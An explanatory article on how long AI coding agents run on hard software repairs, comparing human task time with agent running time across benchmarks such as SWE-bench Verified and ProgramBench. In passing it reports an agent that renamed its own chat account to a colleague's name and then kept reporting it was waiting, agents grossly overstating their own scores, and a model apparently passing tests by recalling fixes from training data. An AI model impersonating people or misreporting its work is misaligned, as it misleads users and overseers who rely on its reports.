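# How long AI coding agents take on hard software repairs, and what task-length measurements show

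## Human working time and agent running time

A coding agent is a language model that writes software features and repairs faults by reading files, running commands and editing code in a loop, with little or no human help. Most routine faults take an agent minutes, but a minority take far longer or end in a repair that does not work. Researchers now use such long tasks to track progress in AI by measuring how long a software task can be before a model usually fails at it. The length of a task here is the time it takes a person. Readers often mistake it for the agent's running time, which can be several times shorter or longer.

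### One repair, from issue to patch

In an invented example, a user of an open-source calendar library notices that a weekly 9:00 meeting moves to 10:00 when the clocks go forward. The user posts an issue (a written report of a fault or missing feature) with a few lines of code that reproduce the error. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, hands the issue to a coding agent.

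A model by itself can only take in and produce text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when the attempt ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, general instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model.

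In the calendar case, the first call might list the project's files, and a later one might run the user's example and show the wrong hour. The model finds that the library adds 168 hours to get from one week's meeting to the next, and edits two lines so that the library works in local time. It runs the project's tests, and one fails because the edit broke all-day events. The model edits again, the tests pass, and it ends with a message that the fault is gone. The resulting set of code changes is called a patch, and the whole attempt, from instruction to final submission, is called a run.

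An agent's closing message doesn't prove that its repair works. In a working project, a maintainer reads the patch and accepts or rejects it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, uses hidden tests that the agent never sees to decide whether its work counts as correct. According to *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), most evaluations of coding agents now follow the format of SWE-bench and its filtered version, SWE-bench Verified. The agent gets an often vague instruction from a real issue and does not see the reference solution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem pairs an issue that people have already resolved with the change that resolved it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others check that existing features still work, because a patch passes only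 if it fixes the failing tests "without breaking existing ones", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it. For the calendar, one hidden test would schedule a meeting across the clock change and check that it is still at 9:00, and another would check the all-day events.

### Time for a person, time for an agent, and work done

Human time is how long a skilled person needs to do a task without AI, whether timed or estimated. Running time is how long the agent takes from start to stop. The amount of work in a run is measured in model calls and in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The word "turn" is ambiguous. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls, while other researchers count every model call as a turn. "Round" is a less ambiguous term for one model call and the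 tool call that follows it.

Suppose a payment program occasionally charges a customer twice, and a skilled engineer needs four hours to repair it, most of them spent discovering that two processes retry the same request. Agent A repairs it in 60 rounds. Each round takes 20 seconds of model output and 20 seconds of running commands, so the run lasts 40 minutes, and the patch passes the hidden tests. Agent B edits the database code, which does not contain the fault, for 240 rounds of 30 seconds each. It stops after two hours with a patch that fails. The human time is four hours in both cases because it is a property of the task, while the number of rounds and the time they take depend on the run.

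Running times also depend on the equipment. If high demand halves the output speed of agent A's model, each round takes 60 seconds and the same 60 rounds, ending in the same patch, take an hour, even though the fault is no harder to repair. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the agent's setup, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which does time agents, lists serving speed among the limits on its results.

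Agents A and B differ even more in how many tokens they read than in running time or rounds. The harness resends the history at every round, so the model rereads the early text each time. If each round adds 1,000 tokens and nothing shortens the history, a run of *n* rounds reads about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. That is 1.8 million for agent A and 29 million for agent B, so B reads sixteen times as much in three times the running time and four times the rounds. Real systems reduce the effect of this growth. Providers reuse stored computation for unchanged text, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, because a model can handle only so many tokens in one call (its context window). Even so, when Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, they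 found that input text, rather than output text, drove the cost.

A long run is often the sign of a mistake rather than a hard task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and note that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 actions reporting that it was waiting for a reply. After 98 actions and 22 minutes, it had copied nothing.

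Bai and colleagues found the same thing across many runs. Two runs on the same task could differ by up to 30 times in tokens used, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The harness also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of one finished feature varied about 2.5-fold across harnesses with the same model.

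### Why human time stands in for difficulty

An agent's running time changes with the server load, so it is not much use for comparing models years apart. The time a human needs for a task doesn't change as models do. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview from a podcast on AI risk, the METR researcher David Rein points out that the tasks in an ordinary benchmark are roughly similar in difficulty. Models therefore go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, he says, and researchers have to start again with a harder benchmark. Human time covers a much wider range and puts very different tasks on one scale. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and a junior one perhaps half an hour. Repairing a neural network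 whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

METR ranks tasks by human time rather than by how few people can do them because, Rein says, the latter mostly measures expertise. Models already have a lot of expertise, and they could solve olympiad mathematics while still struggling with errands not much harder than booking a flight. METR wants a measure closer to the number of actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving an easy differential equation may take equally long for people who know how, though the equation seems harder. Rein largely accepts this, since METR intends to leave expertise out, but it means that human time suits some tasks better than others. One of METR's own long tasks, an attack on an altered version of an old hashing algorithm, depends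 more on knowing the right technique than on completing a long series of steps.

A task is long in the relevant sense when its later steps depend on many earlier ones, so nobody can split it into independent pieces. The usual name for this is a long-horizon task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

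The time a repair takes a person is a fair guide to an agent's effort across a large batch of tasks, but a poor one for any single task. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) sorted the tool calls of six models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the models did more editing, reading, analysis and testing on repairs that developers had rated as longer. Bai and colleagues compared the same ratings with tokens used and got a rank correlation of 0.32, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 the identical order. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

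Task length also depends on how well the person knows the code, so an hour on METR's tasks is not equivalent to an hour on SWE-bench Verified. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, but they are as unfamiliar with the code as a new hire or freelancer would be. A maintainer who knows the code might need much less time. The SWE-bench Verified ratings are annotators' estimates of how long an experienced engineer already familiar with the code would need, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. METR later found those estimates too optimistic.

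In METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers lists further gaps. The timings leave out people who tried and failed, often for reasons that had little to do with the task. If a failed five-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, the measured times would rise. Duration also doesn't capture how messy a job is, and everyday work is messier than a benchmark task with clear instructions and an automatic score. The developer also gives a counterexample from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs. The price of a job should rise with the hours it takes, yet price did not correlate with the models' success. The developer does not know why.

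Most discussions of long tasks quote a model's 50% time horizon, a statistic based on human working time that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent takes or how long it can work alone.

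### The hard tail

Averages don't show the cases that matter most here, which are the few very long runs. Suppose an agent repairs 100 issues, of which 80 take 5 minutes each, 15 take 10 minutes each, and 5 take four hours each. The median, the middle value when the runs are sorted by length, is 5 minutes. The mean is 17.5 minutes, which matches none of the runs. The five longest repairs take more than two thirds of the agent's total time. Statisticians call such a distribution skewed, and its few extreme cases are its tail.

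Most stretches of work by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are short, but a few are much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch between a user's message and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds, while around the start of 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Human working times are also mostly short, with a few long ones. Annotators estimated that 39% of SWE-bench Verified tasks would take under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour, and that just three tasks would take more than four hours. Times vary in a similar way among people attempting the same task, so METR combines them with a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. Across METR's tasks,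 the ordinary mean would also be about 25% higher than the geometric mean.

The hard tail of software repair includes the small share of tasks that need far more time than the typical one, as well as tasks that agents keep failing. Suppose the agent in the example fails on its five longest issues, and the harness stops each of those runs at four hours. We then know that four hours were not enough, but not how long a correct repair would have taken. Averaging only the successful runs gives just under 6 minutes, a figure that leaves out the hard tail.

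### Two readings of "more than an hour"

"Hard repairs take more than an hour" can mean that a skilled engineer would need over an hour for the repair. Hidden tests can measure how often an agent succeeds at work of that size, without anyone timing the agent.

The sentence can also mean that the agent's run lasts over an hour. Then someone has to time the runs and find out whether the hour went into a difficult fault, repeated mistakes or a slow server. A repair that takes a person over an hour does not necessarily take an agent that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a repair that takes an engineer three hours may well take a successful agent less than one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured median running times of 6 to 13 minutes for three current agents left to finish in their own time. Their 222 tasks include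 exam questions as well as programming, though, and a median can hide long runs on the hardest tasks.

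## How long agents run on hard tasks

METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one pass that a person would write in stages, and they need to look up less. Many agents also write code much faster than people do. However, METR's comparison leaves out failed runs, and METR doesn't publish the times behind it. Researchers who have timed agents report averages from under five minutes to an hour and a half, and task difficulty explains only part of that range.

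### Two agents rebuilding the same programs

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an account of the project behind the AgentTime measurements, reports a fivefold gap in running time between two agents with similar scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. Their tasks came from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video software. The agent gets the compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compare the copy with the original. The agent is building a program rather than repairing one, but it goes through much the same loop of running a program, comparing outputs and correcting code.

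Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average, nearly five times as long as GPT-5.5, which averaged 17.5 minutes. Opus 4.8's runs lasted between 10 and 177 minutes, and GPT-5.5's between 5 and 38. Opus 4.8 passed 65.1% of the tests on average, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.5.

Slow commands explain little of the gap, because the agents spent more than 80% of their running time generating text, including reasoning. Their output speeds, 62 and 81 tokens a second, are too close to explain a fivefold gap. The study attributes the gap to the harness and to effort, meaning how much a model reasons before it acts. GPT models took about 2.5 times as many rounds in Claude Code as in Codex. If that ratio held here, Opus 4.8's rounds would also have to last about twice as long as GPT-5.5's to produce the gap.

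The harness can't be the whole explanation, however, because models evidently also differ in when they stop. Yang and colleagues ran nine models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per program, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475. More calls did not reliably produce better copies. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs, while Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.6% with five times as many calls. GPT-5.4, which tended to write nearly all of its code in one step, did not reach 95% on any program.

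Newer models repeated the pattern in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the program's complexity. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code ran for a median of 93 minutes. This time the longer runs scored clearly higher, with 96.8% for Claude Opus 5 against 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Agents' forecasts of their own running time

An agent's own time estimate is poor evidence that a task will take it more than an hour. In the same study, each agent had to begin its output with an estimate in minutes. Opus 4.8's estimates averaged 99 minutes and GPT-5.5's averaged 72, and both varied little from one program to the next. Opus 4.8's estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time in 64% of runs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 did better because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual estimate. On runs that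 it finished in under 25 minutes, its estimates were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

The study also measured how steeply the forecasts rose with the actual run times, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that forecasts rose in proportion to run times, and a slope of 0 would mean that the agent gave the same forecast every time. The slope was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. At a slope of 0.24, a run that lasts ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long.

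Giving the newer models the documentation, and then letting them try out the program before answering, didn't improve their forecasts, and Sol's grew longer. Across the wider set of AgentTime tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 overestimated its running time about threefold and Sol about sevenfold, with the worst errors on short tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) had already found the same bias on very small jobs. GPT-5 finished six programming tasks in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long.

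Agents judge elapsed time better after a run than before it, mostly because their transcripts contain many clues, such as file dates and test reports that give the seconds taken. Removing these time references from the transcripts doubled the errors. Agents also misjudge how much work is left, which affects when they stop more than misjudging time does. After rebuilding the PHP interpreter, Opus 5 and Sol each estimated their own score at around 70%, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

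### Rounds, generation time and tool time

Running time is a sum over rounds. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, a paper on starting tool calls before the model asks for them, write it in roughly this form, where *g* is the time the model spends generating text in a round and *t* is the time the tools take:

*T* = (*g*₁ + *t*₁) + (*g*₂ + *t*₂) + … + (*g*ₙ + *t*ₙ)

If the model makes several tool calls in the same round, they can run in parallel, so the wait is only as long as the slowest call. This saves little time in practice because fewer than one round in ten contains more than one call.

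Suppose a program that exports invoices sometimes drops the last line. An agent that needs 150 rounds of 30 seconds to fix the bug runs for 75 minutes, while one that needs 60 rounds at the same speed runs for 30 minutes. If ten of those 60 rounds also include a full test suite that takes three minutes, the shorter run doubles to an hour, even though the bug is the same and the model does no more reasoning.

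Finding the fault takes many rounds when the error appears far from its cause and the agent has to read through one file after another. Reproducing the fault can add more, since the agent may have to write a script, install an old version of a library, or rerun a program until an intermittent error appears. Building a large project and running slow tests mostly make existing rounds longer. Failed fixes add rounds and can lengthen them, because the agent has to edit, rebuild and test again, then read the new error. If each failed fix takes four 30-second rounds, fifteen failed fixes take half an hour.

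*XAgent* (2026) reports that its repair agent averaged 8.8 minutes per issue. The agent spent about four minutes writing the patch, about three reproducing the fault, 56 seconds generating extra tests and 49 seconds finding the fault. It finds faults by comparing traces of the running program, so an agent that has to search by reading the code could well take longer on that step.

The share of an agent's time spent running tools rather than generating text depends on the work. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov et al., 2026) ran openly available models on SWE-bench Verified and found that tools took less than 5% of the running time. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. In those sessions, tools took about 60% of the time the agents spent responding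 to requests, and the 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of tool time. Doubling the speed of text generation would nearly halve the running time on SWE-bench Verified but cut response time in the developers' sessions by only about a fifth.

On very large tasks, running tools alone can take an agent more than an hour. Yu and colleagues examined 212 published runs from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of project-sized tasks that agents work on for hours. The average run had 242 rounds and spent about two hours and 35 minutes (9,315 seconds) running tools. About 31 commands per run took at least 30 seconds each.

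### Running times on real issues

Most published average times for a single issue are well under an hour. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports an average time of 8.5 minutes and an average success rate of 31.5% across three harnesses and several models. The best model, Kimi K3, usually took longer than average. But Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro also beat the average success rate in much less time than average, and several slower combinations had below-average success rates.

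SWE-bench Verified allows a closer comparison, because different groups have timed agents on it. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports times for three agents on 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Working alone, Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 minutes per task, Kimi Code with Kimi K3 averaged 11.5 and Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 17.5. Zhou and colleagues ran GLM-4.7, an open model, on their own processors in mini-SWE-agent and measured an average of 41.6 minutes. GLM-4.7 took about nine times as long as Codex but resolved a similar share of its tasks, 71.2% compared with 71.0%. The two samples differ, but they come from the same pool of issues.

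Equipment explains part of that difference. Zhou and colleagues ran up to 30 tasks at once, which can slow each task. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which times agents that build mobile apps, treats clock times as comparable only within one environment, because hardware, build servers and the state of the file system affect them. It adds that an agent that fails early can look fast because it has done less work.

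Zhou and colleagues report GPU hours, which are running time multiplied by the number of processors in use. These figures also show how little the running time grew with the human time. For GLM-4.7, the totals work out at about 32 minutes per task for issues that annotators thought would take a person under 15 minutes, and about 48 minutes for all longer ones. So on the easiest issues this agent was slower than the estimate for a person, which is the opposite of what METR remarked. The two findings don't strictly conflict, since METR counts only successful runs and its human times come from people who don't know the code. Still, a slow enough setup can remove an agent's speed advantage over people.

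Few researchers publish the whole distribution of running times. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs AI models for users, comes closest. It compares its 53 tasks with the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, another software-engineering benchmark, using the same nine model configurations and the same harness. The mean running times are fairly close, at 43.3 minutes for SWE-Serve and 34.3 for DeepSWE. But 13 of the SWE-Serve tasks (24.5%) took between one and four hours on average, compared with four of the DeepSWE tasks (3.5%). Both benchmarks cut runs off before four hours, so no task could average longer than that. These figures mix successful and failed runs, so they don't show how long a correct solution takes.

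### Sub-agents working in parallel

Recent harnesses let an agent start sub-agents, which are further copies of the model that work on parts of the task at the same time. Li and colleagues tested whether this saves time by running Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks from five benchmarks, once with sub-agents available and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs costing more than $20,000. Sub-agents lengthened the average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In the other, Kimi Code on ProgramBench, they shortened it by 12 seconds. The agents used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents available as without.

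Results on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single issue, differ sharply from those on LoopsBench, where each task is a long sequence of development steps that build on one another.

| Benchmark | Agent | Minutes alone | Minutes with sub-agents | Solved alone | Solved with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Codex | 4.5 | 5.1 | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code | 17.5 | 27.8 | 83.0% | 59.0% |
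| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi Code | 11.5 | 12.3 | 77.0% | 59.0% |
| LoopsBench | Codex | 17.7 | 18.8 | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| LoopsBench | Claude Code | 74.8 | 91.5 | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| LoopsBench | Kimi Code | 52.7 | 55.8 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

On single issues, sub-agents made two of the three agents much less reliable and none of them faster. On LoopsBench, they helped Claude Code solve six of the 28 tasks instead of two, but added 17 minutes per task. The samples are small and each setting was run only once, so the gain is at best weak evidence that sub-agents help.

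Parallel work can lose time, as it did in one Kimi Code run that had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. The main agent wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, gave 20 sub-agents 22 commands to implement. The sub-agents started within 11 seconds of each other, and the main agent waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported back when the 40 minutes ran out. No agent had combined or tested the pieces, some commands were missing, and the program passed 92 of its 440 tests. The most common failure in the study was similar: the main agent started so many sub-agents, or gave them so much to investigate, that too little time remained for the essential work.

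Sub-agents sometimes save time by working in parallel. In 46 of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, using them made the run at least 20% faster. In one of these, eight sub-agents wrote the supporting files and checks for a text-extraction library while the main agent wrote the central algorithm, and the run took under eight minutes instead of twelve. Hard repairs are seldom this easy to divide, because agents can't start on the fix until one of them has found the fault.

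### Claude Code in everyday use

Around the start of 2026, one in a thousand stretches of Claude Code's work lasted more than 45 minutes. Three months earlier, that threshold was under 25 minutes. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool more and given it bigger jobs. The threshold fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

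These stretches end when Claude finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it, so their length partly depends on users' patience. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Later figures for the longest stretches are higher. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code use in spring 2026 among customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The median stretch lasted one minute, one in a hundred lasted more than 27 minutes, and one in a thousand more than 94. These figures are not evidence of another doubling since January, because the users differ and Jellyfish counts idle gaps as running time. One agent in the sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

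The developers in Zhu and colleagues' logs let their agents run longer. Half of their requests took under 38 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 43.9 minutes. The developers were using agents to build and evaluate research systems, which involves a lot of waiting for experiments.

None of these records shows that the long stretches were hard repairs. Jellyfish Research grouped stretches by length and found that repairs made up about a quarter of the code changes in every group. Long stretches produced more changes of every kind, which suggests that they were larger jobs rather than harder repairs.

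### When a run lasts more than an hour

Some tasks would take an agent more than an hour if it were given the time. On the 50 ProgramBench programs in Li and colleagues' comparison, Claude Code with Opus 5, working alone, averaged 38.7 minutes and passed 1.8% of the tests. The same model in the same harness scored 96.8% in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, where its median run lasted 93 minutes. The two studies may not have used the same programs, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The seqtk task had a 40-minute limit, so the 38.7-minute average suggests that the same limit cut off most of Li and colleagues' Claude Code runs before there was a working program to test. In their comparison, Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 23.4 minutes and passed 53.5%. A short limit can therefore favor agents that stop early and hide how long other agents would have run.

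Yang and colleagues set a much looser limit of six hours, and the agent submitted its work within that time in 98.1% of 1,800 runs. Of the 34 runs that used all six hours, 29 were with Claude Opus 4.6.

Agents often run for more than an hour on project-sized work, provided they keep testing and correcting their code and nothing stops them. Runs that long are unusual for single-issue repairs, where published averages range from 4.5 to 42 minutes. A run far beyond that range may reflect slow builds and repeated failed fixes, or just a slow model. SWE-Serve's tasks fall between these two kinds of work. About a quarter of them average more than an hour, even though all the models use the same harness, and run length there reflects the task. On ProgramBench, run length depends at least as much on the agent as on the task, since Codex typically stops within half an hour on programs that Claude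 Code works on for an hour and a half.

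## Repair benchmarks and the issues agents still fail

Repair benchmarks test agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed. SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. On its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, current models solve nearly all the tasks that would take a person more than an hour. They fail more often on newer and larger tasks. Some of the failures on older benchmarks came from faulty tests.

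### From a resolved issue to a hidden test

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits to a project for review. The researchers restore the code to its state before those changes and use the programmer's own tests as hidden tests. A maintainer might still reject a patch that passes every hidden test.

The method works when the tests check for what the issue describes. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks the result for exactly that input. In another, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is obsolete, so an agent that only makes the setting work will fail. The warning must also match the exact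 words that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove tasks with vague issues or unfair tests from SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks and rated how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were, each from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that remained.

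### Success by human time

The reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need to choose and write a solution, assuming the task was fair. They were not always experts in the code, but they had time to get to know it. The estimates assume the developer can find the solution, though OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would fail some of the tasks.

Only 45 of the 500 tasks are labeled as taking more than an hour, even though OpenAI included as many of these as it could. Of the 1,699 tasks reviewed, 22.2%, or about 377, had such a label. So about one in eight of the long tasks passed the review, compared with more than one in three of the shorter ones. Long repairs were evidently much more likely to have a vague issue or unfair tests.

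When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the tasks in the best harness tested. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page last updated in September 2026, breaks down later scores by time label. The selected models below all ran in the mini-SWE-agent harness, and the number of tasks under each label is in brackets.

| Model | All tasks (500) | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
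|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

The older models' success rates fell steeply as the human time rose, but those of the three newest models in the table hardly fell. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks labeled above an hour, so its 18 failures were all on shorter tasks. Of the 15 tasks Claude Opus 5 failed, 11 were labeled under an hour. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

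The scores also depend on the setup. Claude Opus 5 solved only 83 of the 100 tasks that Li and colleagues gave it in Claude Code without sub-agents, and the choice of tasks can't explain a gap that large.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44 of the 45 long tasks and averaged less than an hour of running time on them. It averaged 3 minutes and 2 seconds per task across the whole benchmark, so even if it had spent no time on the other 455 tasks, the long ones could not have averaged more than 34 minutes each.

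Some of Vals AI's other averages are much longer, but task difficulty doesn't explain them. GLM 5.3 Flash averaged 64 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged just over three, although they used nearly the same number of tokens and solved 92% and 93% of the tasks. GLM-4.7 averaged six minutes, about a seventh of the time Zhou and colleagues measured for it in the same harness. Server speed is the most likely reason for both gaps.

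### What makes an issue hard

Some repairs may take long because they require large changes, though a time label doesn't show the reason. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines, and Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark tests simple edits to existing code. Deng and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of startups, and 858 are held back for later checks. The reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and the tasks include new features as well as repairs.

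Success on SWE-bench Pro dropped sharply as the number of files in the reference solution rose. On changes to more than ten files, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved over 10% of tasks, while openly available models solved almost none. Only 20 to 30 tasks are that large, so these rates are rough. Larger changes probably also have more behaviour to test, so strict tests are more likely to reject a valid solution.

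Measured success also falls when issue reports are vague. Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the hidden tests call. Without these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests, which reject working solutions that use other names or designs, so it doesn't measure how well the agents cope with vagueness.

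Agents usually found the right file even when their patches failed. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 rounds of each failed run and pick one cause. Among the failed patches that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted, 4.9% were in the wrong file, while 50.3% contained a wrong solution and 31.3% a syntax error, meaning code that breaks the rules of the programming language. For GPT-5, the wrong file accounted for 8.8%. Programmers often find a fault hard because the error appears far from its cause. These results suggest that this isn't the main obstacle for agents, although a wrong solution in the right file can still come from misunderstanding a cause elsewhere.

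GPT-5 submitted no patch in 72.8% of its failed runs, nearly always because it misused its tools. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted no patch in 55.9% of its failed runs, usually because it filled its context window or kept repeating itself.

A spending limit added to the failures. In the runs Deng and colleagues analysed, which were limited to 50 rounds and $2 per task, GPT-5 at high effort solved 25.9% of tasks. In their main results, which list no $2 limit, it solved 41.8%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6%. On the startups' private code, no model solved more than 17.8%.

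These scores date from 2025. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's result at medium effort under the $2 limit, so larger budgets may explain part of the rise.

### Faulty tests and known answers

Some of the issues that agents keep failing cannot be solved fairly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or issue text of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

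In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the issue. One SymPy task describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

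The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. When OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, which left about 96 tasks unsolved. The faulty tasks could account for most of those.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, no score could exceed about 84%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 97%, so it must have passed at least 67 of them. A model can pass some strict tests with a good guess, but it can also reproduce the original fix from its training data, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

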